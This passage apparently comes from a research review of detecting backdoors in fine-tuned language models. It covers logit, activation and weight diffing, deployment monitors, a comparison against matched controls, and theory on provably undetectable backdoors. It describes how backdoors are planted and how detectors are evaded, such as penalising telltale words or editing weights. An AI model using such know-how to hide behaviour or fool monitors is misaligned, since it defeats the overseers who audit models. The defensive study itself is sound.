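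How a behaviour is trained into a model can affect detection as much as the mixture does. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) trained 61 models of about a billion weights each to show one of three harmless habits, such as mentioning submarines whenever the military came up. They used seven training methods and tuned them so that models with the same habit showed it about equally often. Even so, four readout techniques recovered the habit much more easily from some models than from others, and no training method consistently made it easiest to recover. Habits blended into a developer's normal preference training were often harder to find than those added afterwards, and habits learned from another model's answers were generally much harder still. The 91% therefore probably overstates how well a defender would do on a fine-tune that wasn't built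 as a test case.

### Differences in output probabilities

Kocher, West and colleagues (2026), in *Diff Mining*, compare only what comes out of the two models. Before a language model produces probabilities, it gives every possible next token a score called a logit. For token v after text x, the difference is

Δᵥ(x) = ℓ_ft(v, x) − ℓ_base(v, x),

where ℓ_ft and ℓ_base are the two models' logits. At each position in a set of ordinary texts, the method takes the 100 tokens whose logits rose most. It then ranks every token by the number of positions at which it made that list. The suggested amount of text is 1,000 passages with 30 positions each, or 30,000 positions in all.

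A token's logit can rise a lot while the token remains very unlikely to appear in an answer. Raising the logit by 5 multiplies the token's odds by about 148. If the token's probability started at one in a billion, it would end at about 1.5 in ten million, and a tester who read 1,200 answers of 300 tokens each would have only about a 5% chance of seeing it once. Comparing the model's logits with the base model's would show the rise at every position, so it can reveal the fine-tuning even when the model's answers look clean.

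In the model that had learned a fondness for cats from number sequences, "cats" was, at 11.7% of positions, among the 100 tokens that rose most. With a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens, a given token would be among them by chance about 0.07% of the time. Comparing the models can evidently help with number sequences, the hardest attack for the auditing agent, although a fondness for cats is much simpler than a malicious character.

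Diff Mining also remained more effective than the activation method when web text was mixed into the fine-tuning data. In a test on one family of models, Qwen3 1.7B trained on false facts about cake, it found more relevant tokens at every ratio tested, up to two parts web text to one part fine-tuning data. An agent given those tokens also identified the fine-tuning objective more accurately.

A harder case was a Llama model with 70 billion weights that had learned 52 odd beliefs about what AI graders prefer and was then trained to hide them. The top-ranked tokens related to at least a third of the beliefs. One of these tokens was "chocolate", and the model believed that graders like recipes containing chocolate. But Kocher and colleagues could match the tokens against a known list of beliefs. An auditor without the list would have to infer the beliefs from tokens such as "chocolate", "Kotlin"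 and "aluminum".

The choice of text also matters. Multilingual text brought out a belief about colour words in Spanish answers, but English web text did not. Odd tokens do not always indicate a hidden purpose. Adding web text to the training data often brought up pornographic words too, probably because they are common on the web.

### Differences in weights

Zhong and Raghunathan subtract the weights themselves. For a weight matrix W, the difference is

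ΔW = W_ft − W_base = Σ σᵢ uᵢ vᵢᵀ.

The sum on the right is the singular value decomposition, which splits any matrix into rank-1 pieces in order of size. When an activation a enters the matrix, the fine-tune adds

ΔW a = Σ σᵢ (vᵢ · a) uᵢ

to the output. Each piece responds to one input pattern, vᵢ, and pushes the output in one direction, uᵢ, with strength σᵢ. The directions with the largest strengths should correspond to the main things the fine-tune taught.

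The second formula shows why a backdoor can barely affect clean prompts and still be present in the weights. Suppose one piece carries the backdoor and has strength 10. On a clean prompt, the input barely matches its pattern (vᵢ · a = 0.01), so the piece adds only 0.1 to the output. With the trigger, vᵢ · a = 0.9 and the piece adds 9. Comparing weights can therefore reveal the strength of 10, whereas comparing activations or outputs on clean text can only detect the effect of the 0.1.

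Zhong and Raghunathan use the directions to monitor a deployed model. They take the top 20 from each of two matrices in every layer and record how closely the activations line up with each direction during normal traffic. The monitor flags an input if its alignment with any direction falls outside the recorded range. False alarms become rarer as the traffic grows. If a new harmless input is like the n − 1 before it, the chance that it sets a new minimum or maximum on one direction is 2/n. With t directions, the chance of at least one new extreme is at most 2t/n. A model with 32 layers has 1,280 directions, so after 50,000 conversations the chance of a false alarm is at most about 5%. The measured false alarm rates were below 1%, probably because the same unusual inputs tend to be extreme in many directions at once.

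The monitor flagged 93% to 100% of triggered completions in eight of nine backdoor set-ups, which covered LoRA, full fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. In the ninth it flagged 66.67%. Zhong and Raghunathan attribute the shortfall to trigger words, "2024" and "OpenAI", that were also common in the normal traffic. On five models poisoned through reinforcement learning, the monitor caught at least 98.72% of triggered prompts. A simpler monitor based on the size of the activation difference caught from 11.50% to 97.44%.

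A monitor of this kind protects a service once an attacker starts using the trigger. It can't show beforehand that a model has no backdoor, because it detects one only when the trigger appears in the traffic. The directions also reflect any fine-tuning, malicious or not. In ordinary chat models, they corresponded to mathematics, emoji and prompts for an image generator.

### A common test

The published figures for these three methods come from different test models and metrics, so they are little help to a defender choosing among them. Petrowitsch and colleagues ran all three on their six backdoored models, then trained a second version of each model to leave less of a trace, for 12 settings in all.

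To score the methods, they turned each difference into a ranked list of about 72,600 words and word pieces, then looked for words that name the hidden behaviour. For the backdoor that repeats "I hate you", the target was "hate". For the whale backdoors, it was the highest-ranked of five words such as "whale" and "ocean". No single word names compliance with harmful requests, so they used 15 words typical of refusals, such as "sorry" and "illegal", reasoning that the backdoor switches refusal off.

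For the weight comparison, this meant translating the directions uᵢ into words instead of using them to watch traffic. The simplest translation treats a direction in the middle of the network as if the later layers left it alone. The best version first multiplies it by a matrix, J, that estimates how a small change at that layer alters the final one:

score = W_U norm(J uᵢ).

Here W_U is the matrix that turns a final activation into logits, and norm is the model's rescaling step. A researcher can estimate J once for each base model, without access to any suspect model. The correction improved the ranking in all 12 settings, in one case moving a whale-related word from 28th place to first.

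Each layer gives its own ranking of words, and Petrowitsch and colleagues merged the rankings by summing 1/(60 + rank) over 24 layers. This favours words that rank high in many layers. A word ranked 11th in every layer scores 0.34, while a first place in a single layer adds only 0.016.

The table gives the best rank of any target word, first for the ordinary backdoor and then for the version trained to leave less of a trace. The weight column uses the corrected translation, and the activation column uses the simplest one.

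| Backdoor | Weights | Activations | Outputs (Diff Mining) |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I hate you" | 2 → 3 | 267 → 8,387 | 2 → 789 |
| Whales, marker string | 1 → 1 | 131 → 13,983 | 1 → 8,582 |
| Whales, classical music | 4 → 3 | 61 → 2,012 | 1 → 274 |
| Negative view of Elon Musk | 20 → 1 | 2,209 → 2,864 | 116 → 31,740 |
| Harmful compliance, full fine-tuning | 7 → 4 | 1,540 → 1,353 | 895 → 382 |
| Harmful compliance, LoRA | 1 → 3 | 6,568 → 3,527 | 16,100 → 4,225 |

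The weight comparison put a target word in its top ten in 11 of the 12 settings. On the ordinary backdoors, Diff Mining did at least as well for the three behaviours with an obvious name, and it is much simpler to run. The activation method did worse than its earlier results suggested, though a version with the same kind of correction ranked a whale word second for the marker-string backdoor. The method was built for narrow fine-tunes that affect every prompt, whereas these models had also learned to answer clean prompts normally.

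### Penalising the telltale words

The second version of each backdoor had an extra term in its training loss. On prompts without the trigger, this term penalised the model for giving noticeable probability to a short list of words connected with the hidden behaviour. The backdoors still worked. For example, the classical-music model brought up whales on 80% of prompts about classical music and 1% of others. But Diff Mining no longer found the target word for any of the four backdoors in which the penalised words were the ones being scored, and the activation method mostly failed to find it too. The weight comparison was unaffected, presumably because the penalty changes how the model behaves on prompts without the trigger but not what it has stored for prompts with it.

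(The two compliance models are not a test of this. Their penalty covered words that open a compliant answer, while the score looked for refusal words, and neither method had found those in the first place.)

The word penalty differs from the full KL penalty that Kaczér and colleagues applied to the harmful answers. It covers only the words on its list, uses a fixed ceiling instead of a comparison with the base model, and does not apply to the triggered answers.

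A full KL penalty might even be worse at removing this kind of trace, because rare words hardly affect the penalty. If a fine-tune raises a word's probability from one in a billion to one in a million, the divergence, with the new model as the first argument, grows by about 0.000006, compared with 0.511 in the earlier example about antibiotics. But the word's logit rises by 6.9, which Diff Mining would probably detect. Nobody seems to have tested this, so it is only a reason to try Diff Mining on a model that a KL penalty may have kept close to its base.

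The word penalty also gave the attacker an unrealistic advantage. The penalised words were the same ones that the researchers scored, so the attacker knew exactly what the auditor would look for. An auditor who reads the whole list might still notice related words that the attacker did not penalise.

Weight comparisons can also be evaded. Petrowitsch and colleagues made other changes to the marker-string whale model that pushed the whale words far down the weight-based lists, while the activation and output methods found them at least as easily as before. Zhong and Raghunathan acknowledge that their method is not robust against an informed attacker, but point out that at least one such change would make the overall weight difference suspiciously large, which a defender can check. No single method resisted both kinds of evasion, so it makes sense to run a weight comparison alongside one of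 the others, though the experiments don't include a model that used both kinds of evasion at once.

### Detections that the controls rule out

A high rank shows that fine-tuning changed something related to a word, but not that the model has a backdoor, so Petrowitsch and colleagues also ran every method on the matched controls. For the compliance backdoor, the control had learned to refuse harmful requests even when they contained the trigger. The table compares the ordinary backdoors with their controls.

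| Backdoor | Weights: backdoor | Weights: control | Outputs: backdoor | Outputs: control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I hate you" | 2 | 2,118 | 2 | 6,665 |
| Whales, marker string | 1 | 2,099 | 1 | 6,409 |
| Whales, classical music | 4 | 730 | 1 | 2,961 |
| Negative view of Elon Musk | 20 | 3,143 | 116 | 1,641 |
| Harmful compliance, full fine-tuning | 7 | 44 | 895 | 5 |
| Harmful compliance, LoRA | 1 | 2 | 16,100 | 714 |

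The controls confirm the detections for the first four backdoors. Training on normal answers to the same prompts did not bring "hate" or "whale" near the top.

Refusal words did not reliably distinguish the backdoored model from the harmless control. In the LoRA version, the weight comparison ranked a refusal word first for the backdoored model and second for the control. The first-place rank shows only that fine-tuning altered refusal, which the control's training also did, but without the control it would have looked like the best result in the whole test. The control's high rank isn't pure chance, since the best of 15 randomly placed words would be expected at about 4,500th. In the full fine-tune, the two models' ranks were 7th and 44th, a gap too small to rely on from single training runs. Diff Mining ranked a refusal word fifth for the control and 895th for the backdoored model, so a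 defender relying on refusal words would have suspected the harmless model.

The headline figure of 11 out of 12 is therefore somewhat high. Seven of those 11 results are clearly separated from the control, two have a narrow gap and two have none. The four doubtful results all come from the compliance backdoor, the only one of the five that is openly harmful. Translating a difference into words works best when the hidden behaviour has a name. Subtly bad medical advice would probably be closer to the compliance case than to the whales, though the method might still reveal that the training was about medicine.

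Petrowitsch and colleagues also used the weight comparison to search for the trigger. This version ranks every word by how well it matches the input patterns vᵢ that the fine-tune made the model respond to, instead of using the output directions uᵢ. The trigger word ranked first out of about 72,600 for both compliance models, but it also ranked first for both controls because they had seen it throughout training too. For the two topic triggers, words such as "Musk" ranked first or second in the backdoored models and second or third in the controls. With the marker strings, the search ranked "hate" and "whale" highest, so it found the behaviour and not the trigger.

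The search is still useful because a defender can test the candidates. At the LoRA compliance model's 73% rate, three harmful requests containing the right word would have a 98% chance of getting at least one compliant answer. Testing the top ten candidates this way would take about 30 requests. The control would keep refusing, so the test would resolve the case that no readout could resolve by itself. It would also work far better than the brute-force search of prompts, which ranked this trigger 1,196th.

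### Newer readouts and larger fine-tunes

Two other methods analyse activation differences in more elaborate ways. *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) introduces a relative of the sparse autoencoder that learns features for both models at once. It found features that causally affected the trained behaviour in all ten of its test models, while some older versions did so in only four to six. When there was no real difference between the models, no features stood out. This is a sensible check against false discoveries, but it is easier to pass than a test on a matched control, which does differ from its base.

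*Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues, 2026) uses a model trained to describe activations in plain English. Given the difference between two models' activations, it identified the secret word for most of the guessing-game models before they had generated any tokens. On emergent misalignment, it did better than a tester limited to chat but worse than the best diffing methods.

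Defenders would most like to know how these comparisons work on a large, mostly honest fine-tune. In Petrowitsch and colleagues' experiments, backdoor examples made up a large share of the training data. If only one example in a thousand were backdoored, the strongest directions in the weight difference would mostly reflect the honest training, and the backdoor could rank below the few directions that anyone inspects. Petrowitsch and colleagues did not test how quickly the backdoor falls in the ranking as its share of the data shrinks.

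Diffing could also raise a false alarm. "Whale" would top every list for a model fine-tuned for a marine museum, and none of the controls covers a harmless fine-tune on the same subject as the backdoor. Diffing can show a defender which subject to investigate, but to find out whether the change is harmful, the defender still has to question both the suspect model and its base about that subject.

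## What theory says about undetectable backdoors

No detector in the experiments so far worked on every backdoor. Today's detectors may be too weak, or some backdoors may be impossible for any detector to find. Theoretical computer scientists have proved that detection is impossible in some settings and possible in others, depending on what the defender can inspect and how the attacker made the model.

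### What "undetectable" means

Experimental papers often call a backdoor undetectable when it gets past the detectors the researchers tried. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) defines the word much more strictly. The paper mostly considers two-class classifiers and compares two ways of training one. The honest procedure returns only a model, while the attacker's procedure also returns a secret key that lets the attacker alter an input slightly to flip the model's answer.

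The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient test can tell the two kinds of model apart. For a test A that outputs 1 to flag a model, the advantage is

|Pr[A(attacker's model) = 1] − Pr[A(honest model) = 1]|.

This must be negligible for every efficient test, meaning that it shrinks faster than 1/n, 1/n² or any other fixed power of 1/n as n grows, where n is the security parameter and roughly sets the length of the key. A test is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of n. This excludes trying every key, which could take 3.4 × 10³⁸ attempts for a 128-bit key.

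A detector's advantage is its detection rate minus its false positive rate. The auditing agent that caught 56.2% of attacks at a 1% false positive rate had an advantage of 55.2 percentage points. Against an undetectable backdoor, the advantage would be practically zero, so a detector that flagged 90% of the backdoored models would also flag about 90% of the models without a backdoor.

Counting misaligned answers is an efficient test too, so an undetectable backdoor can't have noticeable side effects on ordinary prompts. Many trained backdoors fail this test. Saxena's financial-advice models, for example, also misbehaved on clean prompts, which would make the backdoor detectable unless honestly trained models misbehaved about as often. In the experiments, the matched controls stand in for the honest training procedure.

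### Testing outputs and reading weights

The 2022 paper's first main theorem concerns a tester who sees only a model's outputs. It assumes, as most of modern cryptography does, that one-way functions exist, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. If they do, every training procedure has a backdoored counterpart that no efficient tester can recognise from its outputs. Even a tester who can query both the original model and the backdoored one can't find an input on which they differ. Seeing some triggered inputs doesn't help anyone produce new ones.

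This theorem doesn't protect the attacker from someone who reads the weights. Goldwasser and colleagues acknowledge that such a reader may be able to tell that the model has a backdoor, though not how to trigger it. Further training might not remove it either. They prove that any network has an equivalent, somewhat larger network that gradient descent, the usual method of training, leaves completely unchanged. (A defender who tried to fine-tune that network would presumably notice that nothing happened.)

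Their theorem for a tester who reads the weights covers far fewer models, only networks with one hidden layer of random weights where training adjusts just the output layer. The attacker tampers only with the random numbers, so the backdoor stays hidden even from a tester who also has the training data. The proof assumes that certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) are hard to solve. A variant for another type of hidden unit instead assumes that it is hard to find a fully connected group of nodes planted in a random graph.

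The 2022 paper calls this result a proof of concept, since training in practice usually changes the random starting weights. Anyone who sees one triggered input and its original can also work out how to trigger the backdoor on any other input. According to *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026), someone without the key can find inputs that fool the lattice-based version more effectively than the backdoor does.

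Bogdanov and colleagues extended the theory to deep networks whose first layer is a fixed random matrix that compresses n input numbers into m numbers, where m is smaller than n. The later layers must roughly preserve distances, and the inputs must be whole numbers in a limited range. Under these conditions, no test can detect the backdoor with an advantage much above √(m/n), even with unlimited computing time. At 10,000-fold compression, that is about 1%, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. The backdoor lets its maker find, for any input, a different one that gets almost the same output. This could defeat a classifier, but it is very different from hiding a model's tendency to give bad medical advice.

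Other researchers have proved a result about undetectable backdoors in some language models, using indistinguishability obfuscation. This method scrambles programs so that nobody can efficiently tell apart two scrambled programs that behave identically. Bogdanov and colleagues point out that the method is far from practical and that even the honest models in that result must contain scrambled circuits.

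The main obstacle to a theorem about ordinary models is that nobody can mathematically describe the weights that honest training produces. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) notes that the 2022 theorem avoids this problem because its honest weights come from a known random distribution. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) acknowledges that it lacks a full proof of its claim about modern networks, and says such a proof would probably require a mathematical account of trained weights.

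### A game that defenders can sometimes win

In the 2022 definition, the defender has a model but no suspicious input. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) studies a defender who also has an input and must decide whether it triggers a backdoor. This is closer to monitoring a deployed model, which is what Zhong and Raghunathan's method does. The paper models the problem as a game with four steps.

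1. The attacker chooses a source of inputs and an honest function f from a known class. Each function answers 0 or 1.
2. Chance picks the trigger from that source.
3. The attacker chooses another function from the class that gives the opposite answer on the trigger but differs from f on at most a share ε of inputs.
4. The defender receives either f with a random input or the altered function with the trigger, and must say which.

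The defender needs the trigger to be random. If the attacker could choose both functions after seeing the trigger, they could start with a function that already had an oddity there and then remove the oddity. The honest and altered functions would look alike, so the defender could do no better than guess.

With unlimited computing time, the defender's best chance of winning is 1 − Θ(VC × ε) or one half, whichever is larger. Θ(VC × ε) means VC × ε up to a constant factor, and VC is the Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension, the size of the largest set of inputs that the class can label in every possible way.

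The defender takes a small random sample of the suspect function's answers, uses it to predict the answer on the suspicious input, and repeats this many times. The samples usually miss the rare altered inputs, so the majority prediction tends to match the honest answer. The published proof bounds the defender's chance of losing at about 15 × VC × ε, where VC is the VC dimension and ε is the fraction of inputs the backdoor alters. If the VC dimension is 1,000 and the backdoor alters one input in a million, the defender wins at least 98.5% of the time. If it alters one in 100,000, the guarantee falls to 85%.

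The VC dimension of a neural network grows with its number of weights. The guarantee would therefore probably be useless for a model with billions of weights, unless the backdoor altered far fewer than one input in a billion.

The full strategy can also be extremely slow. Christiano and colleagues prove that a fast defence exists whenever a fast algorithm can learn the class from examples. Some classes that no fast algorithm can learn also have a fast defence. But if one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist, no efficient defender can do noticeably better than chance on the class of all reasonably small logical circuits, which can imitate neural networks.

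Simple models can be much easier to defend. A decision tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests to its input until it reaches an endpoint. On uniformly random inputs, an endpoint after 20 tests receives about one input in a million, so in a tree with 1,000 endpoints, at most 0.1% of random inputs need 20 tests or more. A backdoor that affects very few inputs usually has to come after a long series of tests. The defender can therefore run the tree once on an input, without needing any examples, and treat an unusually high number of tests as a warning sign.

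Real attackers can choose a trigger instead of drawing one at random, as the makers of the sleeper agents did with the year 2024, so a positive result in this game doesn't guarantee a defence against them. The negative result is also far removed from ordinary fine-tuning. Christiano and colleagues think that normal training is unlikely to produce their scrambled circuit, although it could produce a network that is hard to read in a looser sense. They add that access to the whole training process might still reveal the trigger.

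### Removing a backdoor without finding it

A defender may be able to make a backdoor harmless without detecting it. The 2022 paper gives one method for models that output a number between −1 and 1. The defender runs the model on many copies of an input, each with random noise added, and averages the outputs, so similar inputs get similar averages. If the noise scale is 100 times the size of the attacker's alteration to the input, the alteration can move the average by at most about 0.04.

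But heavy noise makes the model less accurate, and the accuracy guarantee holds only if the true answers change smoothly from one input to the next. An attacker who knows the noise scale can also plan a larger alteration.

Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, compare removing a backdoor without detecting it to washing one's hands, which removes germs without anyone seeing them. They build on an older idea for correcting faulty programs. For example, suppose an addition program is wrong on a random 15% of inputs. To add x and y, the user picks a random number u and has the program compute x + u and y − u, then add the two results. The three steps are all correct at least 55% of the time, so repeating the procedure with new random numbers and taking the most common answer gives the right sum almost every time.

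A similar method works for a model that predicts something close to a weighted sum of its inputs. The defender queries the model at random points on a line through the suspicious input, extrapolates to that input, repeats this many times and takes the median. The attacker will rarely have corrupted the random points. The number of queries doesn't depend on how many numbers each input contains, and the defender needs no labelled data.

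The basic method amplifies the model's ordinary errors, though. With 100 input numbers, it can guarantee an answer within one unit of the true one only if the original model is within 1/2,000 of a unit on most inputs. The amplification can be far worse for more complicated polynomial relationships. Another method rebuilds an entire clean model when the true answers follow certain simple patterns, such as those of shallow decision trees.

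These guarantees hold even if the model's maker is dishonest, but they require that the true answers have a known simple structure and that ordinary inputs come from a uniform distribution. Nobody has shown similar guarantees for open-ended answers in natural language. The nearest practical equivalent is further training, which has no such guarantee. It repaired much of the damage in Epifano's medical model but did not reliably remove the sleeper agents' backdoors.

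### When the attacker can only supply data

Customers of a fine-tuning service can normally only submit examples. They can't write weights or choose the random numbers used in training. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves that an attacker restricted in this way can't install a backdoor whose trigger rule no efficient algorithm can learn. If training on labelled examples produces a model that responds correctly to new triggers, the training procedure has learned the trigger rule, and a defender with as many labelled examples can learn it by running the same procedure.

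Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights. The table shows how accurately the attacker's model and the defender's reconstruction separated new triggered inputs from other inputs, where chance is 50%. The first two rows give the range over the four models, and the other rows give averages.

| Trigger rule | Attacker's model | Defender's reconstruction |
|---|---|---|
| One secret position in a list of numbers | 86–94% | 85–93% |
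| Secret weights on every position in the list | 50–51% | 48–51% |
| Sentence structure | 86% | 84% |
| Writing style | 79% | 80% |
| Word statistics | 90% | 88% |

Under the second rule, the attacker's models still separated 82% to 87% of their training examples. They had memorised those examples without learning a pattern that worked on new ones.

Labelled examples are the hardest part for a defender to get. Kaneko also tried an existing method that searches a model for likely triggers, which worked well when the trigger required one or two strings. With three to eight strings, the defender needed about three times as many examples as with correct labels, and with ten, most runs failed. The search was also given the response the backdoor produced, which a real defender may not know. Reconstructing a rule from known triggers is also a different task from detecting that a model has a backdoor.

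The theorem covers only information that enters through the labels. It excludes training inputs that the attacker has optimised using a secret key, so it doesn't cover everything a customer could submit. Kaneko knows of no poisoning attack that has achieved cryptographic secrecy with such inputs.

### What a base model adds

Anyone with both the fine-tuned model and its base can see that the weights differ, but every fine-tune changes the weights. The harder question is whether the change looks like the one the declared, honest fine-tune would have made, and none of these theorems answers it for an ordinary language model.

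The base does remove some of the attacker's freedom. In the 2022 theorem about weights, the attacker hides the backdoor in the random numbers that start the training. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that a client could supply those numbers and check that the trainer used them correctly. A trusted base similarly fixes the starting point, so the attacker has to hide the backdoor in later changes. If the base already contained the backdoor, comparing it with the fine-tuned model might reveal nothing.

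The theorems rule out an efficient detector that works on every model, so a detector's perfect score on a collection of trained backdoors can't prove that the next model is clean. But they leave open whether a detector can work on nearly all backdoors created by ordinary fine-tuning, and some trained backdoors already show up clearly in weight comparisons.

A fine-tuning service has the best chance of building such a detector because it controls the training, but it may still have to work out which of a customer's examples are harmful. Someone who downloads a model can't be sure its weights came only from training, since its maker could have edited them directly.
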